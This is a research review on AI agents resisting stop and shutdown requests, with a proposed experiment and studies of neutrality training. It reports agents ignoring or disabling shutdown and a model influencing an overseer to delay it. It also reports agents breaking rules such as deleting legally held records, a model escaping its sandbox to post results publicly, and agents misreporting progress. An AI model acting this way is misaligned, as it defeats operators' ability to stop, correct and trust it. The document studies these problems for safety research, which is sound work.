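Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to do worse with late changes, falling from 44% to 24%. The researchers suggest that smaller models get stuck on outdated assumptions. However, Haiku's apparent decline may not be real. Its reported results at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's for all five kinds of website. This is probably a copying error, since two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly.

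Interruptions can also come while a model is thinking, before it answers. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models' reasoning on math and programming problems at points from 10% to 90% of its full length. When they asked a model to answer faster, it usually shortened the rest of its reasoning. Some late interruptions didn't have this effect, such as those at the 90% point for Magistral Small 1.2 on a set of school math problems. But a model that has almost finished thinking has little left to cut, and even a short acknowledgement of the request could make its output longer, so these exceptions may not reflect a near-completion effect, though they resemble one.

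The researchers also forced models to end their reasoning and answer at once. When this happened early, the models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer. They did this less when interrupted later, presumably because they were more likely to have an answer by then. An agent interrupted early in a task may likewise keep going because it has nothing useful to hand over, which would tend to make resistance higher early in a task than near the end.

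## How to separate work done from work left

Varying when a stop request arrives can't separate work done from work left, because both change together. Psychologists who study failing projects had the same problem. In Arkes and Blumer's airline experiment, the company that had already spent money was also the one with a nearly finished plane.

### Money spent and percentage complete

An experimenter can easily separate spending from progress in an imaginary project by making up each figure independently. Some people might read that a project has used $9 million and is 10% complete, and others that it has used $1 million and is 90% complete. Conlon and Garland compared the two kinds of information in 1993, using a research and development project, and concluded that people's decisions to keep investing seemed to depend on progress rather than money already spent.

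Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated and extended this work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found that progress strongly influenced whether people intended to keep investing, and they saw no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. They favor an explanation called goal substitution, in which finishing a project gradually replaces its original purpose as the goal. An agent that worked this way would still want to finish after its operator had lost interest in the result, as the near-completion view requires.

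Later work found a larger role for sunk costs. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, analyzed the responses of 340 people and found that money spent and progress both affected commitment. The effect of money spent depended on how complete the project was, and it followed a curve instead of rising steadily. An experiment with only two spending levels could not have detected that curve.

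Other experiments found weaker effects or none. *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue* (Dredge, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) varied time spent instead of money, and time is closer to what an agent spends. Neither time spent nor progress had a significant effect, although decisions were more closely related to progress. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) asked people whether to invest more in a project after a first investment, and found no standard sunk-cost bias.

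On balance, these experiments suggest that nearness to the finish matters more to people than how much they have spent. But the preference for nearly finished projects may be partly good sense. If $9 million has paid for 10% of a project, the other 90% will probably cost $81 million. If $1 million has paid for 90%, the rest should cost about $110,000. Someone who ignored sunk costs would probably still drop the first project and finish the second.

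The same arithmetic could hide a sunk-cost bias. When two projects are equally complete, the one that has used more money looks more expensive to finish, which is a reason to quit. A sunk-cost bias would favour continuing, so the two effects could cancel out. An experiment on agents can avoid this by telling the agent exactly how much work remains and making each remaining step equally hard.

### The same ten seconds

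Researchers have tested mice and rats with real waits instead of descriptions of imaginary projects. In a task called Restaurant Row, the animal goes around a loop of four feeding sites, each with its own flavor. At each site, the pitch of a tone indicates how long the wait for food would be, from 1 to 30 seconds. If the animal accepts, a countdown starts, but it can still leave and give up the food. People do a version of the task with short videos and a download bar.

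In a waiting task, researchers can hold the time left constant while varying the time already waited. An animal that accepts a 15-second wait and stays for 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, and so does one that accepts a 25-second wait and stays for 15. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) reports that mice, rats and people were all less willing to quit if they had already waited longer. The time left also affected their willingness to quit, and the two effects interacted.

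Studies that required animals to do more than wait had similar results. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, monkeys had to keep tracking a target for a set time. With the same time left, they were more likely to finish a 7-second trial than a 5-second one. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* measured work in presses instead of seconds, which is closer to counting an agent's steps. The researchers compared how often mice finished based on how many presses they had made and how many they still needed, and concluded that sunk costs contributed to the animals' poor choices.

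As Redish and colleagues explain, Ott and colleagues raised a serious objection to the waiting experiments. An animal has to want the food more to accept a 25-second wait than a 15-second one. The animals with 10 seconds left after a long wait are therefore a group that wants the food more, and they might stay for that reason alone. Ott and colleagues modeled such animals, and the model produced what looked like a sunk-cost effect.

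Redish and colleagues replied by running the model with a simulated animal that accepted every offer. This weakened the selection, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was just as strong, so something else in the model must have produced it. This result is stronger evidence against the model than against the objection, since real animals do choose which waits to accept.

Agent runs that reach step 50 differ from runs that end at step 12, perhaps because the task was harder or the agent was more persistent that time. If the longer runs are harder to stop, the cause might be whatever made them long rather than the amount of work done. To avoid this problem, the experimenter has to assign at random how much work each agent has done.

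Two details of the animal results also matter for testing agents. Redish and colleagues found sensitivity to time already spent mainly when an animal had accepted a longer wait than it would normally tolerate for that food, and the effect disappeared once the time left fell below that limit. An agent may likewise show no bias on a task that is obviously worth finishing. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, mice showed no such sensitivity while all the waits were 15 seconds or less. The effect appeared only after waits of up to 30 seconds were introduced, although the mice had also had more practice by then. A test that compares agents after 5 and 10 steps of work could easily miss an effect that appears after 50.

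### What timing alone can reveal

Suppose the log-odds of non-compliance, meaning the logarithm of the chance that an agent resists divided by the chance that it doesn't, are

a + b·done + k·left

Here, done and left are numbers of steps, and a is the agent's baseline. A sunk-cost effect would make b positive. A near-completion effect would make k negative, because resistance would rise as the work left shrinks.

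In a task of n steps, left equals n − done. Substituting this gives

(a + k·n) + (b − k)·done

Each further step raises the log-odds by b − k, so varying when the stop comes can measure only that difference. The slope is 0.05 whether b is 0.05 and k is 0, or b is 0 and k is −0.05. Because the baseline is also unknown, it can differ between these two cases in a way that makes their curves match exactly. The same curve would also fit an agent with b = −0.02 and k = −0.07, which becomes easier to stop as its past work adds up but much harder to stop as the finish gets closer.

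A flat line means that b equals k, so the agent can't have both effects. It could still have one of them if an opposite tendency cancels it out. For example, it could have a sunk-cost bias but also be more willing to stop when the finish is close.

Comparing tasks of different lengths could in principle separate the effect of work done from that of work left, because k·n then varies from task to task. The recordings that Biyani and colleagues used differ in length, so someone could try to estimate b and k from them. But a 200-step bug fix differs from a 20-step one in more than its length, and a recording may also be long because the model got stuck. Unless the experimenter had set the lengths at random, the estimate of k would include the effects of these other differences.

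### A test on agents

No published study appears to vary work done and work left separately while asking an agent to stop. Barkett and colleagues mention nearness to completion as one explanation of why people stick with failing projects, but their experiments on o4-mini did not vary it. The test described below is a proposal.

The job should repeat a similar step many times, such as updating one configuration file. When the stop request arrives, the agent has updated either 10 or 50 files and has either 2 or 20 left. These four combinations require jobs of 12, 30, 52 and 70 files, assigned at random.

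The first four rows of the table use invented numbers to show what each explanation predicts. In this example, an agent with 10 files done and 20 left resists stopping 10% of the time, and either effect alone can raise this to 30%.

| Files done | Files left | Only nearness matters | Only spent effort matters | Both matter | Only the share left matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
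| 10 | 2 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 20 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| 50 | 2 | 30% | 30% | 62% | 38% |
| 50 | 10 | 19% | 30% | 48% | 30% |

These effects correspond to b = 0.034 and k = −0.075 in the formula. If unclear instructions are the whole explanation, the rate should be about the same in every row.

The last column shows the share of the work left because the café customers seemed to respond to that share. An agent with 20 files left has 67% of a 30-file job to do but only 29% of a 70-file job. With only the first four rows, an experimenter would probably mistake a response to the share for separate responses to the work done and the work left.

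The fifth row helps catch this mistake. An agent with 50 files done and 10 left has 17% of its task to go, as does one with 10 done and 2 left. If only the share matters, the two should resist equally often. If only nearness matters, the agent with 10 files left should resist less. If spent effort matters, whether or not nearness does too, that agent should resist more, given the numbers used here. A weak sunk-cost effect and a stronger pull from nearness could still cancel out, so adding other pairs with matching shares would help. Testing a middle amount of work done, such as 30 files, would also help reveal a curve like the one Moon found.

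### Building the histories

The simplest way to set how much work the agent has done is to give it a prefilled history in which it has already updated 10 or 50 files, and a folder whose files match that history.

A record of 50 steps is longer than a record of 10 and contains more tool calls for the model to copy. To match both, the shorter record can start with 40 steps from a different job, which the agent finished and handed in before beginning the current one. Both records then contain 50 similar steps and put the operator's first instructions equally far back, but one shows 50 steps of work on the current job and the other shows 10. Padding the shorter record with extra text would match the length but not the number of calls.

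If resistance is higher after 50 steps on the current job than after an equally long record that includes an earlier job, the number of tool calls alone is unlikely to be the reason. If resistance is equal, the experimenter could add a short record without the earlier job. More resistance after the long records than after the short one would suggest that agents keep going because they have made many tool calls in a row, whatever the calls were for.

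Some models block prefilled histories, as Claude Fable 5 did in the tests with dead-end searches, and others may detect that they didn't write the steps. As a check, the experimenter could have agents do the work themselves on jobs of randomly assigned length. Some agents would quit or fail before the stop request arrived, and the selection problem that worried Ott and colleagues would return if more of them dropped out of the long jobs. The experimenter should therefore report the dropout rate with the results.

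The stop request should have the same wording in every run and arrive just after a file is finished, so that no file is left half-done. It should tell the agent not to update any more files, however few remain, so that the request is equally clear in every condition.

The harness should check the signature on the stop request itself and show the result next to the request, so that every agent gets the same evidence. Biyani and colleagues let models decide whether to check the signature, and on Terminal-Bench the models checked less often later in the task, so doubts about the sender could vary with timing. Some resistance should remain even with verified requests, because in SWE-chat 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. Many of these agents chose to postpone, and the scoring should separate those that did so to keep working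 from those that agreed to stop but picked the wrong command.

Researchers should tell the agent in half of the runs that the operator will use the files finished so far, and in the other half that the operator will delete them all. If agents resist because they value the result, the difference in resistance between having 2 and 20 files left should mostly disappear when the operator will delete the files. If they have come to value finishing for its own sake, as Garland and Conlon think people do, the difference should remain.

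Deletion should have less effect on an agent with a sunk-cost bias. With the same invented values, an agent that considers only the future would stop in all four original cells, but one with λ = 1 would still resist when 50 files are done and 2 are left.

### What the agent thinks is left

Setting the amount of work left is not enough if the agent misjudges it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes one run in which a GPT model had to fix a phone's internet connection so that its speed reached 200 megabits per second. The model measured 27.5, declared the job done and stopped.

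The researchers had agents handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, made a change but not finished, or finished. The researchers compared each label with the actual state of the simulated system.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly labeled their stage of a task at least 90% of the time before they had changed anything and 87% to 89% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage before the agent had made any change. If those labels reflect what the models believed, an agent halfway through a task may act as though it has barely started.

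Some newer models had trouble at the end of a task instead. Labels from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74% to 100% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error that would make all its labels invalid.) Every wrong label at the end described the work as unfinished. This could be sensible caution, because most of these mistakes came before the customer had given any sign that the problem was solved. But it would weaken a near-completion effect at the end of the task, where one would look for it.

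These labels are only rough evidence of how much work an agent thinks is left. They name stages, so they can't distinguish 2 remaining steps from 20. A model may also track its progress correctly but fail to report it. In a second set of tests, with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues found that much of the mid-task failure came from models leaving out the report or calling a tool instead. Telling the models the true stage did not generally close the gap.

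In the proposed test, each tool result could include a count, such as "50 of 52 files updated". To vary the work left, two agents could receive identical histories except that one count gives a total of 52 files and the other 70, with a folder listing to match. Any difference in how often they stop would come from what they had read about the remaining work. Most real tasks have no such counter, so a positive result would show only that agents resist stopping more when they can see that the end is near.

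The experimenter would still need to check that the agents had registered the count. One way would be to ask each agent, in a separate copy of its conversation, how many steps remain. Zhang and colleagues used this method to ask agents whether search results were useful.

Researchers should ask an agent about its progress before they ask it to stop, because its circumstances can change what it reports. Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and told it that another system would do the remaining step. The share of reports that wrongly claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although just as much of the task was left. A stop request might have a similar effect, since an agent that receives one also learns that it has nothing more to do.

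The main comparison should still use the number of files the experimenter assigned, not the agent's estimate. Agents that believe they are nearly finished may also differ in other ways that could affect whether they stop, such as being more confident in general. The estimates are useful mainly for interpreting a null result. If agents with 2 files left and agents with 20 give similar estimates, the test has failed to vary what they believe, so the null result isn't evidence against the near-completion view.

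Redish and colleagues found that sensitivity to sunk costs depended on the information subjects had about both the time spent and the time remaining. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports a similar finding in people waiting for videos. If an agent's harness has shortened the record of its first 40 steps, the agent may therefore not be sensitive to the work it did in them.

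### How many runs it would take

The number of runs depends mostly on how often the agent resists. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The second column of the table gives the results. The third allows for using each task five times in each cell.

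| Rates to tell apart | Runs per cell if all are independent | Runs per cell with five per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,100 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 760 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,200 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 510 |

Repeated runs of one task give less information than the same number of runs on different tasks, because an agent that resists once on a task is likely to do so again. The intervals that Biyani and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of this effect. Repetition barely increased the variance for some models, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench, where each task appeared 60 times, the variance was about 12 times what it would have been with independent responses. With that much extra variance, the 290 runs in the last row would need to increase to about 3,500.

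With the same similarity between runs but only five runs per task, the variance would be about 1.8 times as large, and the third column uses this figure. Writing 100 tasks and running each five times is therefore much better than writing 10 and running each 50 times. Using the same tasks in every cell should help further, because a task that makes agents more likely to resist stopping would raise the rate in every cell, so its effect would largely cancel out of the comparison.

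To test whether work done matters on average in the four original cells, the experimenter can combine the runs with 2 files left and those with 20, which roughly halves the number needed in each cell. Testing whether the effects of work done and work left strengthen each other requires about twice as many runs per cell as comparing two cells. Detecting a 10-point interaction at rates of 20% to 30% requires roughly 580 runs per cell.

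These numbers make the choice of model and wording important. An experimenter who used a model that almost always obeys could do thousands of runs per cell and learn very little. They could first run a small pilot to look for a combination of model and wording with a moderate rate of resistance that doesn't come mainly from suspicion that the request is fake. With the signature check on Terminal-Bench, for instance, Kimi K3 resisted a scheduled shutdown 11.3% of the time and a plain request to stop only 0.5% of the time. Across all the models, the most common reason for resisting the scheduled shutdown was that the task came first.

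## Whether instructions and training can weaken the pull to finish

Clear instructions should be enough to end resistance in agents that are only unsure of their priorities, but should help less against a trained pull towards finishing. Google DeepMind ended the resistance in the models it tested by clarifying their instructions, but Palisade had less success doing this with Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI.

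*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that in Palisade's tests, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When told to allow it, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Adding that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its current task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

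Unclear priorities are unlikely to explain Grok 4's 67% resistance rate, because the instruction described exactly the conflict the model faced. But stronger wording then almost eliminated the resistance, so if Grok 4 had a pull towards finishing, an instruction could outweigh it.

### Telling agents not to stop

Instructions can also strengthen the pull to finish. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three jobs that they could finish only by breaking a written rule. In one, a store of records had grown past its size limit, and deleting everything the rules allowed still left it too big. The agent could either delete records under a legal hold or stop and report the problem.

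In half of the runs without a user, the researchers added a "persistence harness". It instructed the agent not to leave the task unfinished and prompted it to keep going, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop short of the goal. Across four models, agents broke a rule in 58.3% of runs with the harness, compared with 29.2% without it.

This measures rule-breaking by agents that nobody had asked to stop. An agent that broke a rule after trying to quit was also partly obeying its latest instruction. The result shows that a few sentences can make agents much more determined to finish, but it doesn't show that they would defy an operator who told them to stop.

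Operators have a good reason to add sentences like these, because the same prompts raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on a set of hard optimization problems. Some operators may also be using them without knowing it. The agent software in the experiment, hermes-agent, comes with its own instruction to "keep working until the task is actually complete", which the researchers left in place throughout. Someone who tells such an agent to stop is contradicting an instruction they may never have seen.

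Lee and colleagues also tested whether a user could reduce the violations. They kept the persistence harness on and had a scripted user reply whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop.

| User | Three open-weights models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None, without the persistence harness | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| None | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Gives no response | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Tells the agent to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
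| Expresses trust and tells the agent to keep going | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Asks the agent to justify what it just did | 41.7% | 2.1% |

When the user asked questions, the violation rate for the open-weights models, which anyone can download, fell close to its level without the persistence harness. Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of engagement makes agents safer. But the questions themselves may have contributed little, because the rate also fell, from 68.8% to 47.2%, when the user gave no response and the agent saw only a note saying so. Questioning prevented violations in only 8 more runs out of 144, a difference that could be due to chance.

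All the versions with a user also held the agent's first change to a file or database for approval, so the interruptions may explain most of the effect. That would fit the idea that agents carry on by default until something interrupts them. The user's questions seem to have helped more with GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke a rule in 8 of 48 runs when the user was unresponsive and 1 of 48 when the user asked questions.

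In a further test without a user, an instruction to keep notes on the basis for each decision lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4%. One of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the notes in every run where it was instructed to, but it broke a rule in 54.2% of runs with or without the instruction.

### Permission to stop

An agent sometimes needs to stop without being asked because it has found something that invalidates the rest of its task. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DMAIC-Bench* with 97 simulated industrial projects. For example, an agent should check that a manufacturing process is stable before calculating how well it meets its specifications. If the process is unstable, the calculation is meaningless, and the agent should stop or take another route.

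The researchers paired these cases with others at the same point in the same project, where the check succeeded and the agent should continue. The pairing distinguishes good judgment from a general readiness to quit. On the paired decisions, 13 models averaged 92% when they should have continued and 19% when they should not have.

One explanation is that the models thought they had to complete every step. In another version, the researchers told them that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit. The table shows the results for five of the models across all the decisions in the benchmark.

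| Model | Correct stops | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% → 27% | 82% → 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% → 25% | 78% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

GPT-6 Astra improved the most at stopping when it should, but it also began to stop when it should have continued. Stopping was correct in 52 of the projects' decisions and continuing was correct in 248. GPT-6 Astra made about 29 more correct stops and about 37 fewer correct continuations. Claude Fable 5.1 improved less but continued correctly no less often than before, so permission to stop does not have to make an agent give up too easily.

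Peng and colleagues argue that a bias towards completion can't be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 13 models stopped correctly less than half the time even when they had permission to stop. The errors support this, since only 201 of the 548 failures to stop came after the agent had reported the correct result of the check. In most of the others, the agent had got the check wrong, hadn't done it or hadn't reported it. An agent that doesn't know a check has failed has no reason to stop, even if its bias towards completion is weak.

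The models also sometimes erred towards going back. In two of the 40 paired situations, the agent was supposed to confirm a result and go back only if the confirmation failed, but agents often went back even when the confirmation succeeded.

However, a trained pull to finish might persist even when a model is told it may stop, which would also explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in the table. A follow-up on 32 of the tasks makes this less likely. When the researchers stated the rules about which checks had to succeed, without mentioning completion, DeepSeek's rate of correct stops rose by 25 points to 44%, whereas permission alone had left it at 19%. It continued correctly about as often as before. DeepSeek seems to have needed the rules more than permission to stop. For GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stating the rules cut correct continuations by 42 points.

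The permission settled a priority, but it also counted a justified stop as completion, which stop requests usually don't do. This gave an agent inclined to finish a reason to stop, so GPT-6 Astra's large response is consistent with both a pull towards finishing and a misunderstanding about what the user wanted.

The scoring also makes the failures look worse than they were. An agent failed if it ran a forbidden calculation, even if it left the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of the reports from 11 of the models estimated that agents had relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped. In many of the other failures, the agent wasted work but did not mislead anyone.

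An agent that is given a way to stop may not use it. One experimenter gave Gemma, a small open model from Google, a tool for ending its own run. Gemma never used the tool when it had no information about how many steps were left. With that information, it used the tool in about 2% of runs, always after it had run out of steps. This suggests that a stop tool alone does little to get this small model to stop, but the experiment can't show whether Gemma had a pull towards finishing or never considered stopping.

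### What developers have tried in training

Training could change the tendency to push on, so that operators don't have to foresee every conflict when they write a prompt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Lee and colleagues recount that someone told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model instead followed instructions in the benchmark's documentation to post them on a public GitHub page, which it did by finding a hole in its sandbox.

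The instruction about Slack was clear, but the documentation conflicted with it, so the case could support either view. OpenAI paused access to the model, then improved its training, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Because OpenAI made several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much the training helped.

Ordinary training may involve a trade-off between persistence and prompt stopping. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) compared models trained on different mixtures of examples of when to ask another question and when to stop. Models that asked more often while a task was unfinished tended to stop less often once it was done. Nobody asked these models to stop, but the result suggests developers can't assume the same training will produce both.

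### Having no preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley (2025), a philosopher at MIT, suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does until shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. This training would remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown while keeping its pull towards finishing.

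Such an agent would prefer a 40-step run that fixes a bug to a 40-step run that doesn't, but it would have no preference between a 40-step run that fixes the bug and a 38-step run that doesn't. Thornley defines having no preference as choosing between the two at random. This is different from valuing them equally, because an agent that valued two runs equally would prefer whichever one was slightly improved. This agent would still have no preference between the shorter and longer runs, however large the reward for finishing.

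An agent that chose at random between stopping and resisting would be dangerous. Thornley answers that real agents are never certain when a run will end. A stop request might fail even if the agent cooperates, and resistance might fail too. Both choices can therefore lead to runs of the same lengths, but with different probabilities.

An agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality. For example, if you were happy to let a coin decide between two desserts, you wouldn't bribe the person tossing it. Likewise, a neutral agent never gives anything up just to make a longer run more likely.

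The earlier invented numbers illustrate this for a nearly finished task. Suppose the run has a 5% chance of continuing if the agent obeys a stop request and a 95% chance if it resists, but the effort of resisting counts as a loss of 0.1 for the agent.

| Steps left | Choice | Value if the run ends now | Value if the run continues | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Obey | 0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
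| 20 | Resist | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Obey | 0 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Resist | −0.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

An ordinary agent compares the average results of resisting and obeying. It gains about 1.3 by resisting with 20 steps left and 7.8 with two left. If it values obedience at 5, it shows a near-completion effect, obeying early and resisting near the end.

A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each possible run length. Obeying is better by 0.1 whether the run ends now or continues. If it ends now, resisting is wasted effort, and if it continues, the agent gets the same chance to finish without the effort of resisting. The reward for finishing appears on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. The agent obeys whether it has 20 steps left, two or one, so it should show no near-completion effect.

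A sunk-cost effect should disappear as well. If the run ended now, the agent would have the same sense of waste from abandoning earlier work whichever choice it made, and if the work were finished, it would have none. A neutral agent's behavior therefore wouldn't reveal which effect would have influenced it without the training.

The agent would still try to finish. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developers can even train it to prefer completing tasks sooner. But it wouldn't use any resources to get more time.

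### Rewarding an agent for varying its choice

The usual reward for finishing discourages neutrality. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different reward and first tested it on simple agents that collected coins in a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks in new grids and to language models.

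In each grid, the agent can press a button that delays shutdown, often giving it time to reach a more valuable coin. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering how long its earlier runs were. For collecting coins worth c, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and Cullen and colleagues used 0.9.

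Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. If the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 4 in a long one, either earns the same score before the other factor applies. That factor favors the length the agent has chosen less often. If the agent has chosen the long run all four times so far, the factor multiplies the score for a fifth long run by 0.81 and the score for a short run by 1.23. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

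The training worked well in grids the agents had never seen. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses one length, to 1, for an agent that splits its choices evenly between two. Agents that received the training through two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents with an ordinary reward scored close to 0. The trained agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the value available for their chosen length than the ordinary-reward agents did.

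A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Before training, Qwen chose the long run with 99.5% probability and Llama with 78.9%. After training, both chose it with close to 50% probability on new kinds of task, and they almost always chose the better run of each length.

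The more important test used choices like those in the table above. The models could choose to make a later shutdown more likely. This raised their expected score but lowered their score for every possible length. After training, the average probability of choosing this option fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. A fully neutral model would never choose it. Still, the share of questions on which it was the most likely choice fell from 59% for Qwen and 53% for Llama to 1% or less for both.

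The training had only used runs whose length was certain, so this is evidence that neutrality can carry over to runs of uncertain length. But Llama also became less likely to affect when it was shut down in cases where doing so would have improved its score for every length. It may have learned to avoid such options in general rather than to be neutral. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer to delay shutdown 91% of the time before training and 47% of the time afterwards, a rate that would still be far too high in practice.

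None of these language models was partway through a task when it chose. Each picked from short written options, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer. The experiments therefore can't show whether the training would keep resistance from rising near the end of a real coding job. Researchers could test this by running the proposed file-updating test on two copies of a model, one with this training and one without. If the untrained copy resisted more with 2 files left than with 20, the trained copy should not, provided the training had made it neutral.

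### What a neutral agent might still do

Thorstad objects that this kind of training could make agents much less useful. In a grid where pressing the button gives the agent time to collect many more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it gives up by not pressing. In ordinary work, an agent might similarly fail to ask for more time when it needs only a little more to finish.

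Thornley replies that agents facing uncertain shutdown times can still plan ahead. If the risk of early shutdown is only 1%, developers can train a neutral agent to give up $1 now for $3 later. But Thornley accepts that neutrality can make an agent reckless. If stealing brings in slightly more money than working, both with and without early shutdown, a neutral agent that values only money will steal, even if this makes early shutdown almost certain. Thornley notes that people can at least shut the agent down and retrain it.

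For stop requests, the larger gap in the argument is its assumption that resisting takes extra effort. Disabling a shutdown script takes effort that the agent could have spent on its task. Silently making the next tool call takes no extra effort, and it was the most common form of non-compliance in Biyani and colleagues' tests without a signature check. Thornley discusses a similar exception, in which an agent making paperclips builds its factory on top of the off switch. The agent's ordinary work prevents shutdown even though the agent isn't trying to prevent it.

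Neutrality would therefore be most useful when the harness can end the run without the model, because the agent would have no reason to interfere. If the model has to end the run by choosing not to make another tool call, developers would still need to train it to obey a request to stop. Without that training, a neutral agent might keep working after being told to stop, although it would be no more determined to continue at step 38 than at step 10.
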